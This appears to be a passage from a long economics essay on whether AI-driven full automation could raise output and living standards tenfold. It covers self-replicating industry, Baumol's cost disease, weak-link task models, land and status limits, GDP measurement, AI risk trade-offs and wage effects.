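Once robots can make robots, growth is limited by how quickly industry can copy itself. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated this speed from US input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if the economy makes its own workers and reinvests everything it produces.

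Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The result assumes no inventions beyond AI that can do human work. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change it, because they are a small part of total output.

This is faster than the earlier growth models suggest. The US produces about 41 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. Reinvesting all of that output, with 5% depreciation, would give growth of about 36% a year and a doubling time of just over two years. Binder's economy grows faster because it makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and few of the houses, shops and services that people use, so doubling its output every year would not double living standards.

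The more relevant case is an economy that reinvests half its output, where goods for people also double every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take about five and a half years. But the first doubling of total output would take several years, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, and thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

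Energy needs could lengthen the doubling time. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered industry that used all its energy to make new panels could double its energy supply in about eight months. If half the energy went to making everything else, doubling would take about 17 months. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought essay posted on LessWrong, objected that the essay underestimated the minimum doubling time for this reason. Binder's figure for an economy that avoids fossil fuels is closer to two years than one. But growth could speed up with experience. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

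These calculations describe an economy that doesn't exist. Input-output tables record average purchases in an economy full of human workers, who fix problems the tables don't show. Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented the method, used it in 1945 to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but the 1950 economy was much like the one he had measured. Binder's estimate is better evidence that machines could copy themselves within a few years than that they would do so within one year.

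### What better design could change

Superintelligence would probably find it easiest to reduce the chip time needed for each hour of work. Software already improves quickly, and using a better algorithm doesn't require building anything. AI could also design better chips, choose experiments that need less compute, and plan how to share memory among more agents. In robotics, the company Physical Intelligence already uses software to get precise work out of simple grippers, so robots might need fewer scarce parts.

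Building time is harder to reduce, though some of it depends on organisation. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, while similar projects in the West take two years or more. Better planning might close much of that gap. It would help less with a chip plant waiting for ASML's machines, because ASML and its suppliers would have to expand first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical side of scientific research will advance less than the digital side by the end of the decade.

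Geology and physics set firmer limits. A superintelligence could find ore, extract it more efficiently or design products that need less of it, but it couldn't increase the amount of copper in the ground. Binder estimates that cheap oil would run out once an automated economy had grown severalfold, and that coal and gas would last longer but warm the climate. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, also includes thermodynamics among the limits on the speed of physical growth, but not a scarcity of raw materials.

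Laws could stop growth that is physically possible. Binder thinks no ban on robots would last, because at least one country would always allow them and a state that refused them would see its neighbours get rich. This may be true of factories and mines, but it is less true of advanced chips, which depend on a few companies in a few countries whose governments can control exports. A country that wanted an automated economy without those governments' consent would first have to develop its own chip industry. China has been trying to do this. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

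## Tasks and goods that stay scarce

An economy with plenty of chips, power and robots could still produce far less than its machines allow, because some work stays slow and the supply of some goods can't be increased. The fourth premise of the argument for the tenfold claim is that no such bottleneck holds back total output. How strong an assumption this is depends on how much work machines take over and how well people can substitute abundant things for scarce ones.

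### Weak links and the cost disease

Weak links, the slow tasks that people still need, limit total output however fast everything else becomes. Robots might put up the walls of a house in a day, but the buyers can't move in until an inspector has checked the wiring, and building the walls in an hour wouldn't let them move in any sooner. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a model of the whole economy based on this idea, in which total output stays finite even if the output of every task but one is unlimited.

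In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained how such tasks affect prices, using a horn quintet as an extreme example. A half-hour performance by five players takes two and a half hours of labour, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to use less. The players' pay still has to rise, or they would leave music for jobs where productivity and pay are growing. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

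Suppose an hour of work produces either one shirt or one music lesson, and each costs $20. A family spends $400 a year on ten of each. Then factories learn to make ten shirts an hour, so a shirt costs $2 while a lesson still costs $20. If the family wants equal numbers of shirts and lessons, its $400 now buys about 18 of each, with $36 going to shirts and $364 to lessons. A tenfold rise in productivity in half of this small economy makes the family about 1.8 times better off. Even if shirts were free, the family could buy only 20 lessons a year, twice as many as before.

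Soft Machines' *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* explains that people can spend part of what they save on cheap goods on extra services. "Disease" is a slightly unfair word, since they can end up with more of both. But goods that become cheap shrink as a share of spending, and services that stay slow to produce come to dominate it.

American data fit this pattern. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose in the technologically stagnant ones. As these industries' share of the economy grew, overall productivity growth tended to slow. Not all economists accept the theory, though. When the University of Chicago's business school polled a panel of US experts, 59% agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services more expensive, according to the school's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*.

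Computers are the most relevant example for AI. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that using vastly more of it did not increase its share of income.

### How much automation a tenfold rise needs

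Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and people do all of them. Total output is

*Y* = (average of *y*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *y* is the amount of each task that people do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. We choose units so that every *y* equals 1, which means *Y* also equals 1.

Now let machines do a share *s* of the tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and an unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour as before. Output becomes

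*Y* = ((1 − *s*) × (1/(1 − *s*))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table shows the share of tasks that machines would have to do at no cost for output to rise tenfold. The last column comes from a version of Jones and Tonetti's formula in which workers stay on their old tasks and the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ).

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if half of all tasks become free | Share for a tenfold rise, if workers move | Share for a tenfold rise, if workers stay put |
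|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90% | Impossible |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 44% | 54% |
| 1 | No limit | Any share | Any share |

An elasticity of zero means that people need all tasks in fixed proportions. If fitting a kitchen takes 100 hours of work and machines take over 90 of them, the same crew can fit ten times as many kitchens. At an elasticity of 0.5, abundance in some tasks partly makes up for scarcity in others. When machines do 68% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 3.2 times as much labour, and the abundance of the automated tasks multiplies output by another 3.2, for a total increase of about tenfold.

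The last two columns differ greatly. Much of the gain comes from people leaving the work that AI has taken over. For example, an accountant might retrain as an electrician.

A tenfold rise is possible even if some tasks can never be automated. If machines did 95% of tasks at no cost and people did the other 5%, output would be 20 times higher even with an elasticity of substitution of zero between tasks, as long as workers moved into that 5%. Output would not keep accelerating after that, so a few such tasks are a strong argument against unlimited growth but a weak one against a tenfold rise.

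Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does only cognitive work, supposing that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI does all of it with infinite productivity. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth if nobody changes jobs. The formula above gives a rise of about 80% if all the displaced workers move to other work, still far short of tenfold. For software alone, about 2% of GDP, they find a gain of under 1%.

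### Machine work that is cheap but not free

Machines cost something to run, so a more realistic assumption is that machine work costs 1/*a* as much as human work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cost of producing one unit of output is the square of the average of the square roots of the task costs. Output from the same resources is the inverse of that cost:

*Y* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/√*a*)²

The next table shows how cheap machine work must be for a tenfold rise. The third column assumes that employing a person costs $85,000 a year.

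| Share of tasks machines do | How many times cheaper they must be (*a*) | Yearly cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Share of spending on human tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | $8,500 | None |
| 90% | 17 | $4,900 | 32% |
| 80% | 47 | $1,800 | 63% |
| 70% | 1,900 | $46 | 95% |
| 60% | Impossible | – | – |

The last column shows the cost disease. When machines do 80% of tasks, the remaining 20% account for almost two-thirds of all spending. If machines do 60% of tasks, output would rise only 6.25-fold even if the machines were free.

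Sceptics often make a simpler calculation. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher's October 2026 article in The Korea Times, argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US and British economies, and that this would add only 20% to output. The formula gives about 13%, because people would not want twice as much law and banking. The article's conclusion depends mostly on assuming that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality. That is a reasonable forecast for chatbots, but the tenfold claim is about machines that can do nearly all work.

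### Capital and other omissions

The formulas leave out the cost and supply of capital, though someone has to build the machines and pay for them. They treat a machine that costs a seventeenth as much as a worker as if it used a seventeenth of the worker's labour.

The cheapest machine worker in the earlier calculations about the US economy cost $43,500 to buy. If it wears out at 10% a year and its owner expects to earn 10% a year on the money, it costs $8,700 a year to use, about a tenth of the $85,000 an employee costs. With 90% of tasks automated, output would then rise 6.6-fold. If a rush to buy machines raised the return owners could demand to 20%, the machine would cost about $13,000 a year and output would rise less than fivefold. But high returns would encourage people to build more machines, which would bring the cost back down.

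*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of time. Capital is slow to adjust over a few years, so some of the gains from AI go to capital owners as higher returns, but in the long run the economy can always build more machines. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but GDP is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The paper attaches no probability to this scenario.

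It also shows how slowly labour moves between occupations. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, while wages in other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, are 34% higher than they would be without AI. An electrician's visit costs more even though electricians work no faster, much like the concert in Baumol's example.

Other omissions make the formulas too pessimistic. They leave out the extra machines people would buy with higher incomes, and any faster ways AI finds to do the remaining human tasks.

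### The record of American automation

Jones, who also worked on the extreme scenario, and Tonetti, both Stanford economists, used the weak-link model to explain past US growth before they turned to AI. They asked how much of that growth came from machines taking over new tasks and how much from machines getting better at tasks they already did.

There are no official figures for the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. They call this a heroic measurement. For American private business, the estimated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing each year.

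They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People hardly improved. A college graduate today would probably not invert a matrix by hand much better than one in 1950.

Most growth came from automating new tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving. Those machines would have done a fixed set of tasks, which would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of costs.

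The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The results depend less on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based mainly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss from stopping automation in 1950 is still 57%.

In one simulation of the future, machines can also automate research, and AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2.0% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. Whether some tasks can never be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years, because the economy is nowhere near running out of tasks to automate.

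The other simulation treats AI as a break with the past. Machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. By about 2050, income is 7.4 times the old trend, and people are roughly 13 times richer than in 2020. This simulation produces a tenfold rise in a little under 30 years, but it starts in 2020, and the US economy has grown much more slowly since then.

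What decides between the two is a number they call Φ. With their other assumptions it is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As in the research feedback loop, growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below. With an elasticity of 0.3, Φ is just under 1 at the historical *x* of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's 4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, Φ is 1.3 at the historical *x*. Economists can't measure the elasticity well, and this small change in it is enough to turn slow progress into an eventual explosion.

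The pace of automation matters more for the tenfold claim. At an elasticity of 0.3, free machines would have to replace people in 80% of the work they still do. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining work each year, this would take about 95 years, and at 4% about 40. These estimates assume a constant rate, but the rate rises over time in both simulations.

AI researchers mostly expect it to happen much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the talk's fastest scenario. The post expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists see weak links as serious constraints. Both explanations seem partly right. Past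 automation is good evidence about how an economy responds to a given amount of automation, but poor evidence about how quickly a superintelligence could take over the remaining tasks.

The same problem affects the usual examples of weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence could make those choices itself.

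### Software flaws that AI finds and people must fix

Computer security already has a weak link of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview and partner organisations search important software for security flaws. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck moved within weeks from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

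By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of them as fixed, and maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes over two months.

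Those figures exaggerate the gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger's 217 leaves out many repairs, and that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. Anthropic's wider count (2026) is 629 repaired flaws out of 5,087 reported. In May it was 97 out of 1,596, according to Openwall (2026), a security site. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unrepaired tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500.

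People do the slow steps. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings by November, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 reports and decided that 19 did not describe security flaws.

Repairs go faster where the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. Businesses repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on another Anthropic model, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to their working on their own code. The security company Trail of Bits sends repairs to open-source projects along with its reports, and maintainers had accepted 466 repairs for 2,036 reported bugs, about 23%. The comparison with 12% is rough because the projects differ, but it suggests that AI could remove part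 of this weak link by writing the repairs, and that the rest depends on the people who decide whether to accept them.

### Land and location

Land differs from slow tasks because automation cannot produce more of it. Its share of income is small today, but it could grow for the same reason that the share of music lessons did.

If land takes 5% of spending and its supply is fixed while the supply of everything else grows, how far living standards can rise depends on how easily other things can substitute for land, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

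| Elasticity between land and everything else | Highest possible rise in output | Growth in everything else needed for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 11-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 19-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | Impossible |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise is possible, but land would then account for half of all spending. At 0.3, land alone would prevent a tenfold rise, even if machines did every task for free.

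Farming suggests that the elasticity is not so low, or that technology can make up for it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US agricultural productivity grew 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, or about tenfold in total. Farmers grew far more food without using far more land. Food production is therefore unlikely to be a weak link, and vertical farms or food grown in tanks could further reduce the land it needs.

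Location is harder to replace. There are only so many homes within walking distance of a city centre or a beach. Builders can put more homes on each plot if planning rules allow it, and faster transport can make distant plots more useful. But if everyone's income rose tenfold and the number of homes in the best places stayed the same, people would mostly bid up their prices. Landowners would earn higher rents, but the average person would live no closer to the beach.

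### Status and the human touch

Some goods are scarce because their value depends on other people not having them. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in the 1970s. Examples include a place at the most admired university, an original painting by a famous artist and the largest house in the street. If everybody's income rose tenfold, the price of such goods could rise tenfold too, and the same number of people would have them.

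If positional goods take 10% of spending and their price rises in step with income, people keep spending 10% on them. The other 90% buys ten times as much, so average living standards rise about eightfold instead of tenfold (10^0.9 = 7.9). This loss is modest unless people spend a growing share of their income on competing with each other as they get richer, which they may well do once everybody has enough of everything else. But people can also invent new things to compete over, and a person can be admired in a sport or a hobby without being rich.

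People also want some services from other people. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to stay human for at least several decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sport

These tasks are scarce for different reasons. Rewiring a building is hard for today's robots, but hardly anyone would insist on a human electrician if a robot did the job safely and more cheaply. A negotiation may need a person only because somebody must have the authority to agree. In sport, people pay to see human players. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still follow human tournaments. Care and teaching lie somewhere between wiring and sport, and nobody knows how many patients or parents would accept a machine that was clearly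 better.

Suppose people insisted on human workers for some of today's tasks and everything else were free. By the formula, output could still rise tenfold if those tasks made up no more than 10% of the total at an elasticity of zero, 20% at 0.3, or 32% at 0.5. If the human share were 20% and all workers moved into it, each of those tasks would have five times as many workers as now, so a class of 25 children could have five teachers. Scarcity would then be much milder for work that many people can do, but it would remain for anything that depends on one particular person, such as a seat at a famous singer's concert.

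### How the limits could loosen

Consumers can shift their spending towards what machines make cheaply, but this does not necessarily remove the limit set by scarce goods. Somebody who finds restaurants expensive can eat very good food that a robot cooks at home. In the industries that Nordhaus studied, the real output of the stagnant ones fell relative to the rest as their prices rose. But buyers did not cut back enough to stop those industries from taking a larger share of spending, which is what an elasticity of substitution below 1 means.

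Inventions can replace the slow task itself. Baumol thought the difference between fast- and slow-improving work was a matter of degree, and noted that jet aircraft had made even a travelling professor more productive. A recording lets the same half hour of horn playing reach millions of listeners. Recordings do not replace every concert, but they account for most of the music people hear today. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by treating a new method as an improvement in how machines do an old task, as when farmers went from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox and then a tractor. Their model bases the rate of such inventions on the past. A superintelligence might look first for replacements for the slowest tasks, since these would be the most valuable.

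The elasticity may also be higher in the long run, because firms and households need time to reorganise around a cheap input. Jones and Tonetti note that capital replaces labour more easily when firms can automate further tasks than when the set of tasks is fixed. Korinek and colleagues report estimates of the elasticity between tasks that range from below 1 to above it. Above 1, no task is essential and the weak-link limit disappears. But these estimates come from an economy where prices and incomes changed fairly slowly. Nobody has observed how people would spend ten times their present income, and they might run out of uses for cheap goods sooner than the long-run argument assumes.

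The more tasks machines can do, the lower the elasticity needed for a tenfold rise. If machines could do a third of all tasks at no cost, the elasticity would have to be about 0.8, and if they could do half, about 0.7. Both are well above the values in the two models. If machines could do 95% of tasks, the rise would exceed tenfold at any elasticity, provided that workers could move to the remaining tasks and land did not limit output.

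## From higher output to higher living standards

People might not live ten times better even if machines did all the work and nothing stayed scarce. The fifth premise behind the tenfold claim is that the extra output improves most people's lives. Whether it does depends on what GDP counts, how much extra income benefits people who already have a lot, and who receives that income.

### How statisticians add up output

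To combine haircuts and phones in one figure, statisticians weight each good by its share of spending. The growth of real GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for inflation, is roughly

the sum over all goods of (share of spending) × (growth in quantity)

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to GDP. A rapid fall in its price can shrink that share. For example, if a product's price halves every year while people buy 50% more of it, spending on it falls by a quarter a year. If other spending stays constant, the product's share of all spending drops from 20% to about 1.4% in ten years. Its quantity is still growing 50% a year, but its contribution to GDP growth has fallen from 10 percentage points to 0.7.

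This is often reasonable, because people who have plenty of something gain little from more of it. But Trammell (2026) shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a reliable measure of welfare only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income, but a starving person spends a far larger share of their income on basic food than Musk does.

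Trammell gives the example of an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. As in Baumol's cost disease, concerts take a growing share of spending, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but GDP is lower.

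The example is artificial, but it shows that GDP could greatly understate the benefits of superintelligence if superintelligence kept inventing things that were slow to produce at first. Trammell accepts that richer countries are generally better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the long run. Jones and Klenow, in *Beyond GDP*, also find a close match between GDP per person and a broader measure of welfare, although the gaps are often large. But these patterns don't show that the future with the highest GDP would be the best one.

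Services that have always been free have no weight in GDP, however much people use them. One proposed remedy is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service, and to add that value to GDP.

AI output is hard to measure. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that this output grew roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality. Weighted by the sector's share of the US economy, about 0.8%, that growth could add as much as about 2.7 percentage points to GDP growth (0.8% × ln 27), more than the whole economy's usual growth rate. Few Americans would say that their living standards were improving more than twice as fast as usual. Much of the output probably went to other businesses, and a quality-adjusted unit of AI work may be worth less to its user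 than the adjustment implies.

GDP can also overstate gains. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) points out that if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to strengthen their case, neither gains a lasting advantage. The same is true of competing advertisers. A fast-growing economy also has to invest more of its output. If GDP rose tenfold while the saving rate went from 25% to 40%, consumption would rise only eightfold. If the saving rate reached 50%, consumption would rise less than sevenfold.

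### A free cure for a common disease

Suppose a country has 100 million people and a GDP of $5 trillion, or $50,000 each. Five million of them have a disease that costs $20,000 a year to treat, so treatment makes up 2% of GDP. Then AI discovers a free cure. GDP falls by up to $100 billion until the doctors and nurses who treated the disease find other work. Patients who were too ill to work may get jobs again, which raises GDP. But if the cure mainly keeps two million more retired people alive, GDP per person ends up at about $49,000, 2% lower than before, even though hardly anyone would want to give up the cure.

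Better treatment sometimes cuts spending. Brookings' *Has the United States bent the health care cost curve?* cites statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent expensive illnesses, and surgery that no longer requires a hospital stay. In 2024 Americans spent almost $1 trillion less on health care than the government had projected in 2010, according to Brookings' *Why is spending on health care slowing?*, though better treatment is only one possible reason.

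Official statistics measure medical output mainly by the services that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies provide. *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector* (Ackley, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) counts health gains instead, and estimates that productivity in US health care grew about 1.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, compared with an official figure of 0.16%. Health care is about 17% of GDP, so the correction would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point to growth in the whole economy. The result depends on the value given to a healthy year of life, and on how much of the rise in life expectancy is due to medicine rather than to causes such as healthier habits. Under some of the paper's assumptions, the correction is close to zero.

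The value that income figures miss could be very large over a century. Nordhaus asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. As Jones recounts in *Life and Growth*, Nordhaus concluded that the gains in health care and income were about equally valuable, although average income had risen sevenfold.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards from the value people put on staying alive. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to accept an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. People whose lives get better should demand more to accept the same risk. By this method, welfare over a lifetime in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculation from consumption gives about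 a doubling. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. A rate four percentage points higher would imply that welfare has fallen by more than half, which is hard to believe.

### Ten times as many gadgets and the same house

Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on housing and 70% on things that machines can make. If machines then make ten times as many of these things while the amount of housing stays the same, the measured rise in output depends on the weights given to housing and to machine-made goods.

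| How to weight the two | Measured rise | Share of spending on housing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices throughout | 7.3-fold | – |
| Current prices, if spending shares stay constant | 5-fold | 30% |
| Current prices, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | 2.7-fold | 81% |

The physical change is the same in every row. Statistics agencies typically update their weights, so the lower two rows are closer to what they would report. Even the 2.7-fold rise may sound generous to a family of five in a two-bedroom flat. (Land and status goods could cause the same problem.)

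### What extra income is worth

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common measure of welfare that reflects this is the logarithm of income, under which each tenfold rise adds the same amount. A person who goes from $2,000 a year to $20,000 then gains as much welfare as an average American who goes from $86,000 to $860,000. The first rise takes $18,000 a year and the second takes $774,000, which would be enough to make 43 people on $2,000 a year ten times richer. The American would get half of the welfare gain by the time their income reached $272,000.

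Extra income may lose its value faster than that. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a standard formula in which a number γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption. When γ is above 1, welfare cannot rise past a ceiling, however much consumption grows.

Jones applies the formula to a choice about catastrophic risk. If AI raises consumption 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10/1 = 10 years of consumption. Today a year of life is worth about six, since Americans value it at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, so at some point they should stop using AI.

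At γ = 1 they should stop only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about a third. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. A tenfold rise would take 23 years and carry a 21% risk, which would be worth taking at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, AI would not be worth using at all, even at γ = 1.

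A second model compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year and treats the danger as a single risk at the start. The first three columns of figures below apply Jones's formula to a tenfold rise, on a scale where death is 0 and life today is 6. The last two give the highest risk of extinction worth taking in the second model.

| γ | Welfare today | With ten times the consumption | With unlimited consumption | Risk worth taking for growth of 10% a year | The same, if people also live twice as long |
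|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 6 | 8.3 | No limit | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 7 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, a tenfold rise in consumption provides at least 90% of the benefit that unlimited consumption could. Longer lives are worth far more, because extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. Coey (2026) therefore speculates that people in a world with safe and very capable AI would spend much of their income on living longer.

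Jones says that the yearly risks are made up and that the models can't settle whether to stop AI. The models also leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. But they help explain why people might reasonably disagree. People who are poor or less averse to risk have more reason to gamble on a tenfold rise than people who are already comfortable. The gamble may also get worse with time. Jones has since argued that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link.

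### A richer average and the same median

Take 100 people whose average income is $86,000, and suppose that this average rises tenfold.

| | Income now | Income later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people | $50,000 | $55,000 | 1.1-fold |
| 10 people | $410,000 | $8.1 million | 20-fold |
| Average | $86,000 | $860,000 | 10-fold |
| Median (the person in the middle) | $50,000 | $55,000 | 1.1-fold |

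If welfare is measured by the logarithm of income, this group gains about a sixth as much as it would have if everyone's income had risen tenfold. To give everyone a tenfold rise, the ten would have to transfer about $40 million a year to the ninety, or 47% of the group's total income. Few if any rich countries collect that large a share of income in tax today, and they spend much of what they collect on public services.

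Transfers could be smaller if wages rose or if more people owned the machines.

### When automation lowers wages

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) simulates an economy in which better technology eventually makes people poorer. People live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work in the first, saving 20% of what they earn, and spend all their savings in the second. Workers either write code or provide services that machines can't, represented by prayers. Machines and code together make all other goods, represented by corn.

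Code lasts for only one period until a breakthrough lets 70% of it survive into the next. New code becomes more valuable, so wages rise 7.6% and many people switch to writing it. National income peaks at 7.8% above its starting level. But old code accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with the work of programmers who have died. In the long run, wages fall to 24.8% below their starting level. Young people can then save less, and much of what they save goes into buying the rights to old code rather than new machines. The stock of machines shrinks by about two-thirds, and national income falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. People who are young when the breakthrough happens are 14% better off over their lifetimes, while those born much later are 16.5% worse off.

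The outcome depends heavily on the saving rate. If the young save 85% of their earnings instead of 20%, national income ends up 16.8% higher, although wages still fall slightly. The outcome also depends on the assumption that parents leave nothing to their children. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, thinks this describes real families fairly well, since older generations in rich countries have left large public debts. But the very rich do leave fortunes, and they would own most of the machines. If they kept reinvesting, as the models of explosive growth assume, the stock of machines would grow.

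The breakthrough in the simulation is also much smaller than superintelligence. It makes code last longer, but nothing can replace the workers who provide services, and machines can't do research. The difference in size may matter. Using a related model in *Robots*, three of the same economists, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), find that small advances in robots can make people poorer in the long run even when large ones make them richer. They also find that redistribution between generations can let everybody gain.

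Falling wages could also reduce output by leaving firms with too few customers. Imas argues in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that output could shrink if most people couldn't afford what machines make and the owners already had all they wanted. The owners seem unlikely to stay satisfied for long, because they could always build more machines or pay for rockets. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that a central bank could turn such a slump into a boom by stimulating spending, though it might face a difficult choice between inflation and unemployment.

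### When wages rise

Other models predict better outcomes for workers. In a well-known one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, machines take over old tasks while people keep inventing new ones that only people can do at first, so there is always demand for human work. Kotlikoff doubts this, because AI can already develop some new products. There is much more reason to doubt it with superintelligence, which would be better than people at inventing tasks and at doing most of the new ones.

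*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 regions of the world with automation proceeding ten times faster than its recent trend. In this scenario, US GDP in 2050 is more than 70% higher than it would otherwise be. Wages rise for every group, but very unequally. Between 2022 and 2060, yearly pay rises by about $10,000 for the lowest-earning 76% of Americans and by $350,000 for the top 4%.

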